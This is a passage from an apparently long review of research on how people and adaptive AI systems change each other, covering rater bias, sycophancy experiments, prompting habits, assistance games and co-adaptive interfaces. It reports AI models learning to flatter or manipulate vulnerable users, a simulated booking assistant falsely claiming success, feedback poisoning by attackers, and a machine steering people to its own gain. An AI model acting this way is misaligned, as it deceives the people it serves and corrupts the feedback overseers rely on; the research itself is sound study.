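Reading users' reactions perfectly would have prevented the collapses caused by polite resignation, because those shoppers knew they had received nothing. It would not have helped in the therapy setting, where vulnerable users really did approve of the responses, but their approval was a poor guide to what was good for them.

In both studies, users sometimes give misleading feedback because they can't see the outcome. The customer who believes a false booking confirmation and the one who thanks the model for cancelling flights are both sincere. A developer can correct for this by checking the booking or the database before training on the conversation, but no database records whether advice about drinking was good for the person who asked.

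The failures also look different to the developer. When a model learns to please its judge, its ratings rise. Williams and colleagues tested the highest-rated version of each model because a company would normally choose that one. When a model learns from misread reactions, it gets worse at its job, which Kongsilp's morning tests detected within a day. Without such tests, the owner of an assistant that learned privately on a phone might see only a gradual decline.

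The two problems could also occur together. Kongsilp's model couldn't change the reader, but it could have learned to end conversations in ways that made customers say thank you. The nightly training mostly imitates accepted attempts. In early experiments, Williams and colleagues got similar manipulation just by imitating the highest-rated conversations, though more slowly and less reliably. Kongsilp measured task completion, which would not distinguish a model that had become better at eliciting thanks from one that had simply become worse.

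Kongsilp suggests learning from what users do afterwards, such as returning an item or cancelling a booking, because people don't do these things to be polite, and their actions can reveal a mistake they couldn't see at first. This would catch a wrong purchase, but it would help less with the chatbot that talks people out of travelling, because they have nothing to cancel. Malicious users can also corrupt feedback. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) examines the threat from attackers whose only access to a model is giving feedback on its outputs.

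### Simulated users and real people

Simulated users can reproduce people's average preferences without reliably predicting individual ones. Kirk and colleagues repeated their experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant, based on that person's background, values and stated preferences. Overall, the simulated users ranked the four models in the same order as the people did. But they picked an individual's favourite model only 32% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. People's own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 69% of the time.

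Compared with real people, the stand-ins also chose different topics, varied less and were much more influenced by where a model appeared on the screen. They rewarded sycophancy about as much as people did, which gives some support to using simulations to study it. But a method that adapts to each user could do well with the stand-ins and still adapt poorly to the people they represent.

More realistic simulated users may narrow the gap. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) trains models to write messages that a judge can't distinguish from a real user's, but it leaves open whether the reasoning behind the messages resembles a person's.

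A harder limitation is that these simulated users, like the fixed judges in the training experiments, don't change. Williams and colleagues started every conversation with a new user, so no user returned with a new habit or opinion. Kongsilp's shoppers followed the same probabilities on the last day as on the first. A real customer might stop being polite after the tenth failure, learn to phrase requests in a way the model can handle, or come to expect less from it. Programming the simulated users to change would not show how real people change, because the results would only follow from the rule the designer chose.

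Between Kirk and colleagues' surveys in 2023 and 2025, the share of participants who used language models daily rose from 5% to 32%. When the researchers showed participants their original descriptions of how AI should behave, 92% agreed that these still reflected their preferences, although 47% made edits. The share asking for personalised guidance rose from 42% to 50%. Simulated users built from the 2023 profiles could not have predicted which participants would change their minds, and the surveys cannot show how much of the change came from using the models.

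## Studies of people: how users and raters change

Experiments can show why people change more easily than surveys can, because they can randomly assign who uses a chatbot every day. They can also distinguish between changes that look identical to a developer. Suppose a woman used to reject a chatbot's first two drafts of a letter and now accepts the first. She may have learned to give better instructions and so get a better first draft, or she may have come to like the chatbot's style or stopped noticing its mistakes.

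People's feedback becomes more informative as they learn to use an AI tool, but misleading if their judgment becomes less accurate or less independent. If their tastes change, the developer has to decide whether to serve the old tastes or the new ones.

### Praise depends on what came before

A person's feedback can change even when their goal doesn't. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues asked online workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing any green ones. The trainers rated each step on a slider from −50 (punishment) to +50 (reward).

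The researchers had scripted the dog's behaviour. For the first two walks, it crossed the green squares, took a safe but roundabout route, or took the best route, depending on the trainer's group. On the third walk every dog took the roundabout route, so all the trainers judged an identical first step. Trainers whose dog had been crossing the green squares gave that step an average of +9.8. The average was −18.3 from trainers whose dog had already been taking the roundabout route, and −10.8 from those whose dog had been taking the best route.

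Only the first group differed significantly from the others. MacGlashan and colleagues report these results without the number of participants, and ratings varied widely within each group. Still, the change from reward to punishment is hard to explain if people score each action only on its merits.

A trainer who rewards improvement is roughly reporting the *advantage* of an action:

$$A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s)$$

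$Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the total reward the learner can expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $V^{\pi}(s)$ is what it can expect from its usual behaviour. Suppose a bad action is worth 0, a middling one 6 and the best one 10. The middling action has an advantage of +6 for a learner that nearly always takes the bad action, but −4 for one that reliably takes the best action.

Once the learner always takes the best action, that action's advantage is zero. This could explain why trainers give less feedback as a learner improves, though they may also just get tired. An algorithm that expects a fixed score can misread the silence and unlearn what it has been doing right. MacGlashan and colleagues' own algorithm, COACH, instead treats the feedback $f$ as an estimate of the advantage and changes the policy's parameters by

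$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, f\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. They used it to teach a robot five behaviours. It isn't a complete solution, because Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, found that COACH can perform sub-optimally under three kinds of feedback, including this one. They proved that a modified version converges for all three.

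RLHF avoids part of the problem by using comparisons. If a person judges two responses against the same expectation, $V$ lowers both scores equally and cancels out of the difference. It doesn't cancel when people rate a single response with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, so users of a poor model might approve of a middling answer that users of a good model would reject. A developer who pooled a year of these ratings would be mixing different standards, which is a reason to prefer recent ratings even if nobody's taste has changed.

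### Teaching raters to answer as the algorithm expects

COACH adapts the algorithm to the way people give feedback. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) instead taught people to give the kind of feedback an algorithm assumes.

Most algorithms assume that people comparing clips of behaviour prefer the one with the higher *partial return*, the total reward earned in the clip. A rival assumption is that they prefer the clip with less *regret*, which measures how far its decisions fall short of the best possible ones. Suppose a vehicle loses 1 point per move, gains 1 for a coin and gains 50 for reaching the goal, which is six moves away. In one clip the vehicle makes three moves towards the goal and loses 3 points. In the other it makes three moves away from the goal but picks up a coin, so it loses only 2 points and has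 the higher partial return, even though the first clip has less regret.

A rater who judges by partial return will prefer the clip with the coin. But the vehicle in that clip now needs nine more moves to finish instead of three, so it can end with at most 39 points instead of 44. A rater who judges by regret will therefore prefer the other clip. An algorithm that assumes one rule while people follow the other will learn the wrong reward.

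The researchers first taught all participants how a similar game awards points. In one experiment, 39 people could see each clip's partial return, 43 could see its regret and 42 saw neither. In another, ten people learned to calculate partial return, ten learned to calculate regret and ten had no such training. Each of these 30 people then compared 50 pairs of clips. In both experiments, people's choices fitted the intended rule significantly better than the control group's ($p < 0.01$). Rewording the question had less consistent effects.

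The training also did not always transfer to a new game. People learned a rule in the delivery game and then compared clips from a spaceship game. Those trained on partial return still followed their rule more closely than the control group did, but those trained on regret did not. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that regret is so hard to calculate that learning it and then a new game tired people out.

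Even when such training makes people's choices conform better to a rule, it doesn't guarantee a better reward model. The researchers had set the points themselves, so they could check whether an algorithm recovered them. Rewards learned from people trained on regret led to near-optimal behaviour more often than those learned from the control group. Rewards learned from people trained on partial return did comparatively poorly, even though those people's choices conformed to the rule.

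Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that their method changes how people express preferences without changing the underlying reward function. That is plausible for a game in which the experimenter sets the points, but the experiments couldn't test whether it holds for personal values, because participants judged by the game's points rather than their own tastes. A rater who spends weeks learning to penalise informal condolence letters may come to dislike them, or may just be following the instructions. The researchers also cite studies in which annotators overrode their own judgements because they believed their answers would shape a learning system.

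### Small biases that grow

People may also learn from a model without anyone trying to teach them. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024, *Nature Human Behaviour*) reports experiments with 1,401 people. In the main one, 50 people saw sets of 12 faces, each set for half a second, and said whether the faces were on average more happy or more sad. Half the sets were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time.

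A neural network trained on their answers classified sets as "more sad" 65% of the time. A new group of 50 people then judged 300 sets with this network. For each set, they gave their own answer, saw the network's, and could then change theirs. The share of initial answers that were "more sad" rose from 50.7% in the first of six blocks to 61.4% in the last. People had picked up the network's bias and were applying it to new faces before seeing its answers.

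The control experiment replaced the network with people. Fifty participants studied the original group's answers and then judged new sets, answering "more sad" 54.8% of the time. Another 50 people saw these answers instead of the network's, and their own judgements did not change significantly (51.5% "more sad", against 50.6% beforehand). They also deferred less often, switching their answer in 11% of disagreements with another person, compared with 33% for participants who disagreed with the network.

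This control alone can't show that people trust AI more, because the human partners were also less biased than the network. Two further groups of 50 were mistaken about the source of the answers. People who saw the network's answers but believed they were a person's reached 55.3% in the last block, and people who saw human answers but believed they were an AI's reached 54.6%. The network's stronger bias and the AI label therefore both contributed.

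The network exaggerated the bias because its training labels were noisy. When Glickman and Sharot trained it on correct labels with a 3% bias, its answers had a 3% bias too. When they trained it on random labels, 53% of which were "more sad", it gave that answer every time. This maximises accuracy, since "more sad" is right 53% of the time and random guessing only half the time.

RLHF can exaggerate a slight preference in a similar way. If people choose one of two responses 53% of the time, the Bradley-Terry model gives it a reward only 0.12 higher than the other. If both responses start out equally likely, the optimal policy would also produce the preferred one 53% of the time with $\beta = 1$, but 77% of the time with $\beta = 0.1$.

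The same kind of learning can make people more accurate. In another task, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots moved right, working in turn with an accurate algorithm, a noisy one and one that overestimated by about 25 points. The accurate algorithm reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points, while the biased one raised their average overestimate from 0.6 to 2.7 points. Participants believed that the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, although the two had influenced them equally. Asking raters whether a model has affected their judgement may therefore miss harmful influence.

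An ordinary image generator had a similar effect. When Glickman and Sharot asked Stable Diffusion for pictures of a financial manager, 85% of the results were White men. Participants chose which of six people was most likely to be a financial manager. The share who picked the White man rose from 32.4% to 38.2% after they had seen the pictures, but didn't rise in a control group that looked at fractals.

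These experiments show both halves of a feedback loop in which people bias a model and the model biases people. But the researchers didn't retrain the network on the newly biased answers, so the runaway growth in bias that the lock-in hypothesis predicts is still an extrapolation.

### Flattering advice

Moral judgments are harder to score than judgments about faces. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first tested how often 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini, endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. The models did so 49% more often than people did. On Reddit posts where the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

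Three preregistered experiments with 2,405 Americans then compared flattering replies with candid ones. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had already reported two of the experiments under the same title. The effects below are differences on seven-point scales.

| Set-up | People | Effect of flattery on feeling "in the right" | Effect on willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read one reply about an imagined conflict, in a warm or a machine-like style | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
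| Read one reply about an imagined conflict, supposedly from a person or an AI | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Discuss a real conflict from one's own life with a model for eight turns | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 |

The effects were smallest in the most realistic experiment, where flattery lowered willingness to apologise or make amends by about 10%. Flattery may have this effect because the flattering model was much less likely to mention the other person or how they might see things.

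Neither a machine-like style nor a label saying that the reply came from an AI made a significant difference, although the label did matter in the face task. Flattery affected people more when they thought the adviser was objective, so telling users that they are talking to an AI may not help much if they regard AI as impartial.

Each participant received either flattering or candid replies, so the experiments can't separate the effect of flattery from that of candour, which may have made some people more willing to apologise. They also measured whether people intended to make amends, not whether they did. The imagined conflicts came with a community verdict to compare people's judgments against, but the real ones didn't, so people who became more convinced they were right about a real conflict weren't necessarily less accurate.

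The most troubling result for RLHF is that people in both of the earlier experiments rated the flattering replies about 9% higher for quality. They also trusted the flattering model more and were keener to use it again. This is the problem with final reward that Carroll and colleagues described. Collecting these ratings more often would bring the flattery into training sooner.

### Trials that last for weeks

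A single conversation can't show whether people get used to flattery or come to depend on it. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying over time* (2026) followed people who repeatedly discussed personal dilemmas with a flattering AI for weeks. The AI consistently made them feel good in the moment, but it didn't make them more intellectually humble or more connected to the people in their lives, as support from other people typically does. They also began to approach their close relationships differently and to find human interaction more effortful and less satisfying.

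That change matters for feedback as well as well-being. Friends and relatives can tell someone that an AI's advice was bad, so a person who turns to them less often has fewer chances to learn that a reply deserved a low rating.

Not every long trial finds an effect of the chatbot's design. *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) describes a four-week randomised trial of extended chatbot use in which Fang and colleagues found no significant effect of the conditions they assigned. Participants who used the chatbot more were lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and more prone to problematic use. The trial can't show whether heavy use causes loneliness, lonely people seek out chatbots, or both, because participants chose how much to use the chatbot instead of being randomly assigned an amount.

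The effects may also differ outside personal advice. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) examines them in discussions of opinions and in feedback on writing, such as an email to a property manager about noisy neighbours. Flattery is more obviously harmful in feedback on writing, because a user who wants a better email needs to hear what is wrong with the draft. In the opinion study, participants reported their views again after a conversation of at most seven turns, so it too measures the immediate effect.

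### Learning to prompt a better model

People's behaviour can change because they get better at using a tool. *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (2024) reports an experiment from December 2023 in which 2,059 people tried to reproduce a target image with an image generator. The researchers randomly assigned them to DALL-E 2, the newer DALL-E 3, or DALL-E 3 with GPT-4 rewriting their prompts. Participants didn't know which model they had or that the system might alter their prompts.

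The experiment addresses a limitation of tests that run old prompts on a new model. Such tests measure whether the model can draw a better picture from the same prompt, but not the gains that can come when people see what the model can do and write different prompts. Because the target image was fixed, changes in the prompts should reflect skill rather than a new taste in pictures.

Hidden prompt rewriting makes it harder for users to learn which prompts work. If someone adds a detail and the picture improves, the cause may be that detail or something else GPT-4 added. A constantly updated model could create a similar problem, since users couldn't tell whether a better answer came from a better prompt or a recent update.

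### Habits in usage logs

An experiment lasting a few minutes can't show whether people keep adapting. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno, 2026) looked for adaptation in about 140,000 WildChat sessions by 7,955 users from April 2023 to May 2024. It separated what people asked for from how they asked. In "please write a Python program", the program is the request and "please" is part of the expression.

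For the 2,032 users who were active longest, new kinds of request kept appearing at a steady rate, while new kinds of expression soon became rare. The researchers' fitted curves give these averages:

| Sessions so far | Kinds of request tried | Kinds of expression tried |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.1 | 2.2 |
| 20 | 13.8 | 3.5 |

Each user's prompts grew more alike over time, and this pattern disappeared when the order of the sessions was shuffled. Prompts from different users did not grow more alike, so users weren't all discovering the same best way to write a prompt. Most seem to have found something that worked well enough and kept to it.

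Early wording also predicted later wording. People who wrote "please" in any of their first five sessions used it in 29% of their later sessions, compared with 2.5% for everyone else. Zhu and colleagues interpret this as a lasting effect of early experience, but polite people may be polite throughout. Their statistical model gives each user a separate baseline, but whether someone said "please" early on is also fixed for each user, so the model can't cleanly separate habit from temperament. The researchers acknowledge that their data can't establish causes.

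Switching to a new model may weaken these habits. Among 246 people who moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, the first GPT-4 prompts differed from the last GPT-3.5 prompts far more than those last prompts differed from one another. These users may have started exploring again, or they may have saved GPT-4 for different work. They also knew they were switching. Users of a model that changes slightly every few hours get no such cue, so they might keep habits that suited an earlier version.

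*Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) found even less adaptation in a mainstream product. The study followed 11,905 apparently new users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot over six months of 2024, sampling people at every level of activity. Over the time each person used it, their messages became 6% to 10% more complex, and their rate of completed tasks rose by at most 2%. The completion figure is rough because a language model did the labelling, and two people who checked a sample agreed with each other only 62% of the time.

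Changes across the whole user base were about three times as large, mainly because people who joined later behaved differently from the start. Differences between light and heavy users were about ten times as large, and most of that difference was also visible early on. Comparing expert users with beginners can therefore overstate the effect of practice. A trend across all of a chatbot's users, such as the falling diversity that Qiu and colleagues measured, could likewise come partly from new arrivals. Following the same people over time, as Qiu and colleagues also did, is a better test of whether people change.

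The two studies disagree on whether users generally explore less over time. Copilot users pursued 10% to 30% fewer kinds of task and subject by the last quarter of their active days. On WildChat, however, Hicke and Tomlinson found that light and moderate users explored more over time and that heavy users showed no significant change. The WildChat result is compatible with Zhu and colleagues' finding that phrasing narrows while requests keep diversifying. WildChat users resembled Copilot's heaviest users more than its typical ones. Both studies had to identify WildChat users by internet address, which can count several people as one or one person as several.

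Using a chatbot for fewer things isn't necessarily a loss of independence. Someone who tries one for travel plans, jokes and spreadsheets and keeps using it only for spreadsheets may have learned what it does well, or may have given up too early on something useful. Researchers can't tell which from the logs.

### How long the changes last

| Study | What changed | When the researchers measured it |
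|---|---|---|
| MacGlashan and colleagues | The standard for praise | On the third of three short walks |
| Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues | How people express a preference | Straight after training |
| Glickman and Sharot | Accuracy of people's own judgements | During or just after the task |
| Cheng and colleagues | Conviction and willingness to make amends | Straight after one reply or conversation |
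| *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* | Approach to close relationships | Over weeks of use |
| Zhu and colleagues | Phrasing of prompts | In logs covering about 13 months |
| Hicke and Tomlinson | Range of uses, with little change in skill | In logs covering six months |

The studies that best identify causes are mostly the shortest. Glickman and Sharot showed that a biased network altered people's judgements, but they say further research is needed to determine whether the bias lasts. The usage logs show habits that persist for months but not what produced them, and a habit of phrasing is weak evidence of a person's values. The trial of repeated conversations with a flattering AI comes closest to showing both what causes a change and how long it lasts, but it followed people only while they were still using the AI.

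Researchers would need to take an AI system away and test the person again later to show that it had caused a lasting change in their preferences. Developers could do this with paid raters at little cost by giving them the same set of comparisons before a six-week contract, at the end of it and a month afterwards. The set should include some items with known answers. If raters' answers to those items changed, their accuracy had changed, while changes on the other items could reflect a new taste or a better understanding of the instructions. None of these studies followed paid raters through months of judging one model's responses, so the evidence that such work changes them is still indirect.

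## Experiments in which person and machine both adapt

Most of the studies of people used a machine that didn't adapt, and the judge was fixed in most of the training experiments. Researchers in game-playing AI, robotics and medical engineering have tried to let the person and the machine adapt at the same time. Their tasks are much simpler than conversation, but these researchers can measure how well the pair performs and, with more difficulty, which side changed.

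### A shared goal that only one side knows

An *assistance game* is a mathematical model of helping someone. A person and an assistant act in the same environment and earn the same reward, but only the person knows the goal, $\theta$. Both try to maximise

$$J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{t-1}R(s_t, a_t^{H}, a_t^{R};\theta)\Big]$$

where $s_t$ is the state at step $t$, $a_t^H$ and $a_t^R$ are the person's and the assistant's actions, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The assistant has to infer $\theta$ from what the person does.

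In RLHF, the person judges responses from outside the task, and a response that only looks right can score as well as one that is right. In an assistance game, the reward depends on the person's real goal. The simulated booking assistant that learned to claim success when its tool had failed would have earned no reward for that claim in an assistance game, because the traveller would still have had no ticket.

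In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) also expect such an assistant to ask more questions. RLHF usually optimises one response at a time, so a clarifying question gets no credit for the better answer it leads to. An assistance game counts the reward from the whole interaction.

To get these advantages, someone has to supply the true goal of every practice task and a way to measure progress towards it. An assistance game represents uncertainty about what a person wants but not changes in it, because the goal stays the same throughout the game, whereas Carroll and colleagues' model lets $\theta$ change at every step.

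### Building a house without seeing the plan

Earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues built one with more than $10^{400}$, based on Minecraft, a video game in which players build with blocks. Only the person sees the plan of the house to be built. Placing or breaking a block earns one point if the action is correct and loses one if it isn't. If the assistant estimates that a block has probability $p$ of being correct, it expects to earn $2p - 1$ points on average by placing it, which is a gain only when $p$ is above 0.5.

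PPO, the usual algorithm for RLHF, did badly at this. An untrained assistant's guesses are nearly always wrong, so early in training it mostly learned that building loses points, and it ended up doing almost nothing. Even the best version built only 7% of the house. That version was rewarded only for its own actions. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous, because an assistant might gain reward by stopping the person from building.

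Their own algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates working out the plan from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. A neural network reads the history of the game and predicts which block belongs in each space, what the person will do next, how much reward is still to come and which actions look promising. The assistant then searches ahead:

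1. It picks an action that looks good or that the search has rarely tried.
2. It samples a likely action for the person from the network's prediction.
3. It works out the resulting state and estimates the reward by averaging over the plans it considers possible:

$$\hat R = \sum_{\theta} R(s, a^H, a^R;\theta)\;\hat p(\theta \mid h')$$

where $h'$ is the history including the new actions.

4. It repeats these steps until it reaches a situation it hasn't examined, estimates the value of that situation and uses the result to update its view of the earlier actions.

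Training brings the network's suggestions closer to the search's choices and its predictions closer to what happened. With a simulated player, the assistant raised the completed share of the house from 70.8% to 79.8% and cut the player's building actions from 200 to 158. It did just as well without searching during the test, so the network had already learned what the search would have added.

### Learning to help from 18 recorded games

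The assistant practises with a simulated person, so its quality depends on that simulation. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight simulated people. After five minutes, two that simply maximised reward had completed about 96% of a house, while real people had completed 42%. Assistants trained with these two did worst when paired with other simulated players. Models that imitated people, based on 18 recorded games by five players, predicted single actions well, but their small errors accumulated, and the best of them completed only 17% of the house in the same time. Combining imitation with search gave 44% and produced the best assistants.

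Sixteen people then each built the same house five times. The first build was for practice. In the other four, they worked alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant that imitated a human helper, and with an expert human helper, in varying order. They rated AssistanceZero 3.1 out of 5, the imitating assistant 1.7, and the human expert 4.0. They needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone.

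Players were impressed by how the assistant handled corrections. If it built a wall too high and the player broke one or two of the extra blocks, it removed the others. It did this without any change to its weights. The network has a memory of the game so far, so one broken block changes its predictions about the rest of the wall. In a simulated test without this memory, the assistant's contribution fell from 25% of the house to nothing. A model can therefore adapt quickly to a person even if its developer rarely updates it.

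The experiment doesn't show that assistance games beat RLHF. The researchers left out a full RLHF comparison because it is hard to say whether a single step left is better than a step up. After its initial training on simulated play, the imitating assistant had only nine recorded games with a human helper to learn from. Real players surely learned during their five builds, but the researchers varied the order to cancel out that learning rather than study it.

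### Co-Alignment's artificial partners

*Co-Alignment* makes the stronger claim that mutual adaptation works better than adapting only the AI. In its main experiment, an AI crosses an $8 \times 8$ grid but sees only the nine squares around it. A partner sees the whole map and sends short messages, such as "N" or "3". They share a reward for reaching the goal, with deductions for steps, collisions and long messages.

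The partner is a neural network. It has some human-like imperfections, such as garbling 5% of its messages, but the algorithm trains it in much the same way as the AI. In simplified form, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda_A\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_A\|\pi_A^0) - \tau_A\big]_+ + \lambda_H\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_H\|\pi_H^0) - \tau_H\big]_+ + \dots$$

Here $\pi_A$ and $\pi_H$ are the policies of the AI and its partner, and $\pi_A^0$ and $\pi_H^0$ are their starting points. Each bracket is zero until a policy has moved further than its budget, $\tau$, and then becomes a penalty. The remaining terms favour simple messages, similar internal representations and few interventions by a third network that acts as an instructor.

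The pair succeeded 85.5% of the time, compared with 70.3% for a baseline in which only the AI adapted. But the baseline also lacked the instructor, the system for inventing messages and the component that matches representations, so any of these could account for the gap.

The follow-up tests in *Co-Alignment* raise a bigger doubt. They change one setting at a time, supposedly in the same environment, yet all 15 variants succeed between 3% and 16% of the time, compared with 85.5% for the original system. The paper doesn't explain why every small change would lower the success rate so much. The 15 rates are also all multiples of 1/32, which suggests 32 episodes per variant rather than the 500 the paper describes.

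Even if the main result is right, it concerns two networks, so it isn't evidence about whether people do better when an AI adapts with them. A designer can calculate how far a network has moved from its starting policy and penalise the difference, but can't do that to a person.

### Robots that lead or follow

Robotics researchers have tested mutual adaptation between people and robots. *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) describes a person and a robot carrying a table, which they can turn clockwise or anticlockwise. If they try to turn it in different directions, the person may switch to the robot's direction.

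Nikolaidis and colleagues call a person's inclination to switch their *adaptability*. *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (2017) explains that their model assumes people base decisions on only the last few interactions. The robot estimates a person's adaptability from how they respond. Suppose it initially assigns equal probability to a stranger being flexible (switching after 80% of disagreements) or stubborn (switching after 20%). If the person refuses to switch, the probability that they are flexible falls from 50% to 20%. After a second refusal it falls to 6%, and the robot should probably give way.

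In a table-carrying study described in *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017), teams performed significantly better when the robot also encouraged the person to adapt to it than when it only adapted to the person, and people trusted both kinds of robot about equally. The improvement came from the many people who switched to the robot's strategy. The review *Mapping Human-Agent Co-Learning and Co-Adaptation* (2025) lists 69 participants for the study.

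*Mutual Adaptation in Human-Robot Co-Transportation with Human Preference Uncertainty* (Mahmud, Li and Wang, 2025) describes a robot that leads until the person prefers a conflicting path and a measure of stubbornness passes a threshold. The researchers ran a study with 20 people but demonstrated the performance gains in simulation.

Guiding people helps here because the robot's plan is better by a measure that doesn't depend on their opinion. Adaptability measures only how readily someone gives way, so a robot with a worse plan could mislead the same adaptable people. A chatbot could use the same kind of inference to find users who are easy to persuade, and Williams and colleagues' model learned to do something similar with its vulnerable users.

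### A cursor controlled by muscles

The closest physical analogy to a continuously updated chatbot may be an interface that reads electrical signals from the muscles or brain. A *decoder* turns these signals into movements of a cursor or artificial limb. As people learn which signals produce the movements they want, the decoder also learns to interpret their signals.

Madduri (2024), in *Modeling and Shaping Human-Machine Interactions in Closed-loop, Co-adaptive Neural Interfaces*, asked 14 people to follow a moving target with a cursor that they controlled by tensing their forearms. A decoder matrix $D$ converted the signals $u$ from 64 electrodes into the cursor's velocity, $v = Du$. Each five-minute trial began with a random $D$, so at first participants could barely control the cursor.

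Roughly every 20 seconds, the computer worked out the decoder $D^*$ that would have best served the person over the previous 20 seconds. It could do this without asking because it assumed that they were always trying to reach the target. It then blended the old decoder with the new one:

$$D_{\text{new}} = \alpha D_{\text{old}} + (1-\alpha)D^*$$

The slow version used $\alpha = 0.75$ and the fast version $\alpha = 0.25$. After three updates, or about a minute, the original decoder still made up 42% of the slow version but less than 2% of the fast one.

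People's tracking improved significantly more with the slow decoder than with the fast one. The way they controlled the cursor also seemed to change more. Madduri suggests that the fast decoder may have changed too quickly for people to keep up.

### Two learners correcting one error

A simple example shows how two good learners can interfere with each other. Suppose the cursor lands 10 centimetres too far left. The person corrects a share $p$ of the error and the decoder a share $q$, both at the same time, so the remaining error is

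$$e_{\text{new}} = (1 - p - q)\,e$$

If the person and the decoder each correct the whole error, the cursor lands 10 centimetres too far right, then 10 centimetres too far left, and so on forever, although either alone would have fixed the error at once. If the person corrects half the error, the decoder should ideally correct the other half. In that case, the error still shrinks away if the fraction the decoder corrects, $q$, is anywhere below 1.5, but the swings grow if $q$ is higher. The best speed for the decoder therefore depends on the person's speed, but the decoder doesn't have to match it exactly.

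Simulations in *A Framework for Optimizing Co-adaptation in Body-Machine Interfaces* also showed that a fairly broad range of learning rates for the machine suited a given user. Madduri's pilot tests are consistent with this, since a middle setting of $\alpha = 0.5$ worked about as well as the slow one.

The rates also determine who adapts more. In the example, the person makes a share $p/(p+q)$ of the correction. When $p = 0.5$, the person's share is 83% with a slow decoder ($q = 0.1$) and 36% with a fast one ($q = 0.9$). A fast machine leaves people with less to learn, which may be welcome in a gadget but not in rehabilitation or teaching.

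Interference between learners could explain Madduri's result, but so could noise in the decoder. The fast decoder relied more heavily on the latest 20 seconds of data, so it would have been noisier even if the person had never adapted.

The review *Neural Plasticity in Sensorimotor Brain–Machine Interfaces* reports that fully retraining a brain interface's decoder every day disrupts people's learning, while with occasional adjustments they develop signs of skill similar to those they develop with a fixed decoder. Training experiments with an artificial judge can't detect this disruption, because the judge has no learned skills that an update could disrupt. A new chatbot that does better on every test could still at first be worse for someone who had learned to work with the old one.

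Theorists disagree about whether the machine needs to keep adapting. *Encoder-Decoder Optimization for Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Merel, Pianto and colleagues, 2015) shows that, under its assumptions, co-adaptation can't beat the best possible fixed decoder with a user who learns it optimally. *Co-adaptive learning over a countable space* (2016) proves that, under mild assumptions, co-adaptation can beat learning with a fixed decoder. The results may be compatible, since an engineer rarely knows the best decoder for a new user in advance. Adaptation can find it, and the machine could then stop changing.

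### When a fast machine helps, and when it exploits

Speed can also help people. Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023), in *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, ran three experiments with 20 people in each. Participants moved a mouse or finger to make a bar on a screen as short as possible. The bar's height depended on their own action, $h$, and on a machine's action, $m$, which they couldn't see. The machine had a different aim, which was to minimise

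$$c_M = \tfrac{1}{2}m^2 - hm + h^2$$

For any given $h$, the machine does best by copying it ($m = h$). To see why the machine's speed matters, suppose the height of the person's bar is $(h-4)^2 + m^2$ (a simpler formula than the experiment's). If the machine moves slowly, $m$ seems constant while the person experiments, so they settle on $h = 4$. The machine gradually follows them to 4, which makes their bar taller. If the machine copies them instantly, $m$ changes with $h$ as they experiment, so they settle on $h = 2$, where their bar is shortest.

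| Machine's behaviour | $h$ | $m$ | Person's cost | Machine's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly approaches the person's action | 4 | 4 | 16 | 8 |
| Copies it at once | 2 | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| Reacts twice as strongly ($m = 2h$) | 0.8 | 1.6 | 12.8 | 0.64 |

The first experiment found this effect in real people. As the machine adapted faster, their choices shifted from the slow outcome to the fast one, and their costs fell. In this experiment, a fast machine was as predictable as a fixed rule, whereas Madduri's fast decoder was harder to predict because every update replaced the rule the person had been learning.

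The last row of the table shows that the machine can gain while the person loses. It does this by reacting more strongly than it needs to, which changes what is best for the person to do. In another experiment, the machine found such a strategy by trial and error. It tried two slightly different rules, measured how well it did under each and moved towards the better one. Over repeated rounds, it steered people close to the outcome that was best for itself, which left them worse off even though they were still making the best choices available to them.

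The machine only had to compare two versions of its behaviour, without knowing what people wanted or planning to manipulate them. Companies compare versions of their products in a similar way, although their data are much noisier and their aims usually overlap more with their users'.

In the remaining experiment, the machine estimated how each person would respond to its actions and chose its best rule given those estimates, which moved the outcome in people's favour. Modelling how people adapt can therefore help or harm them, depending on the machine's objective and on how it uses the model.

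### Working out who adapted

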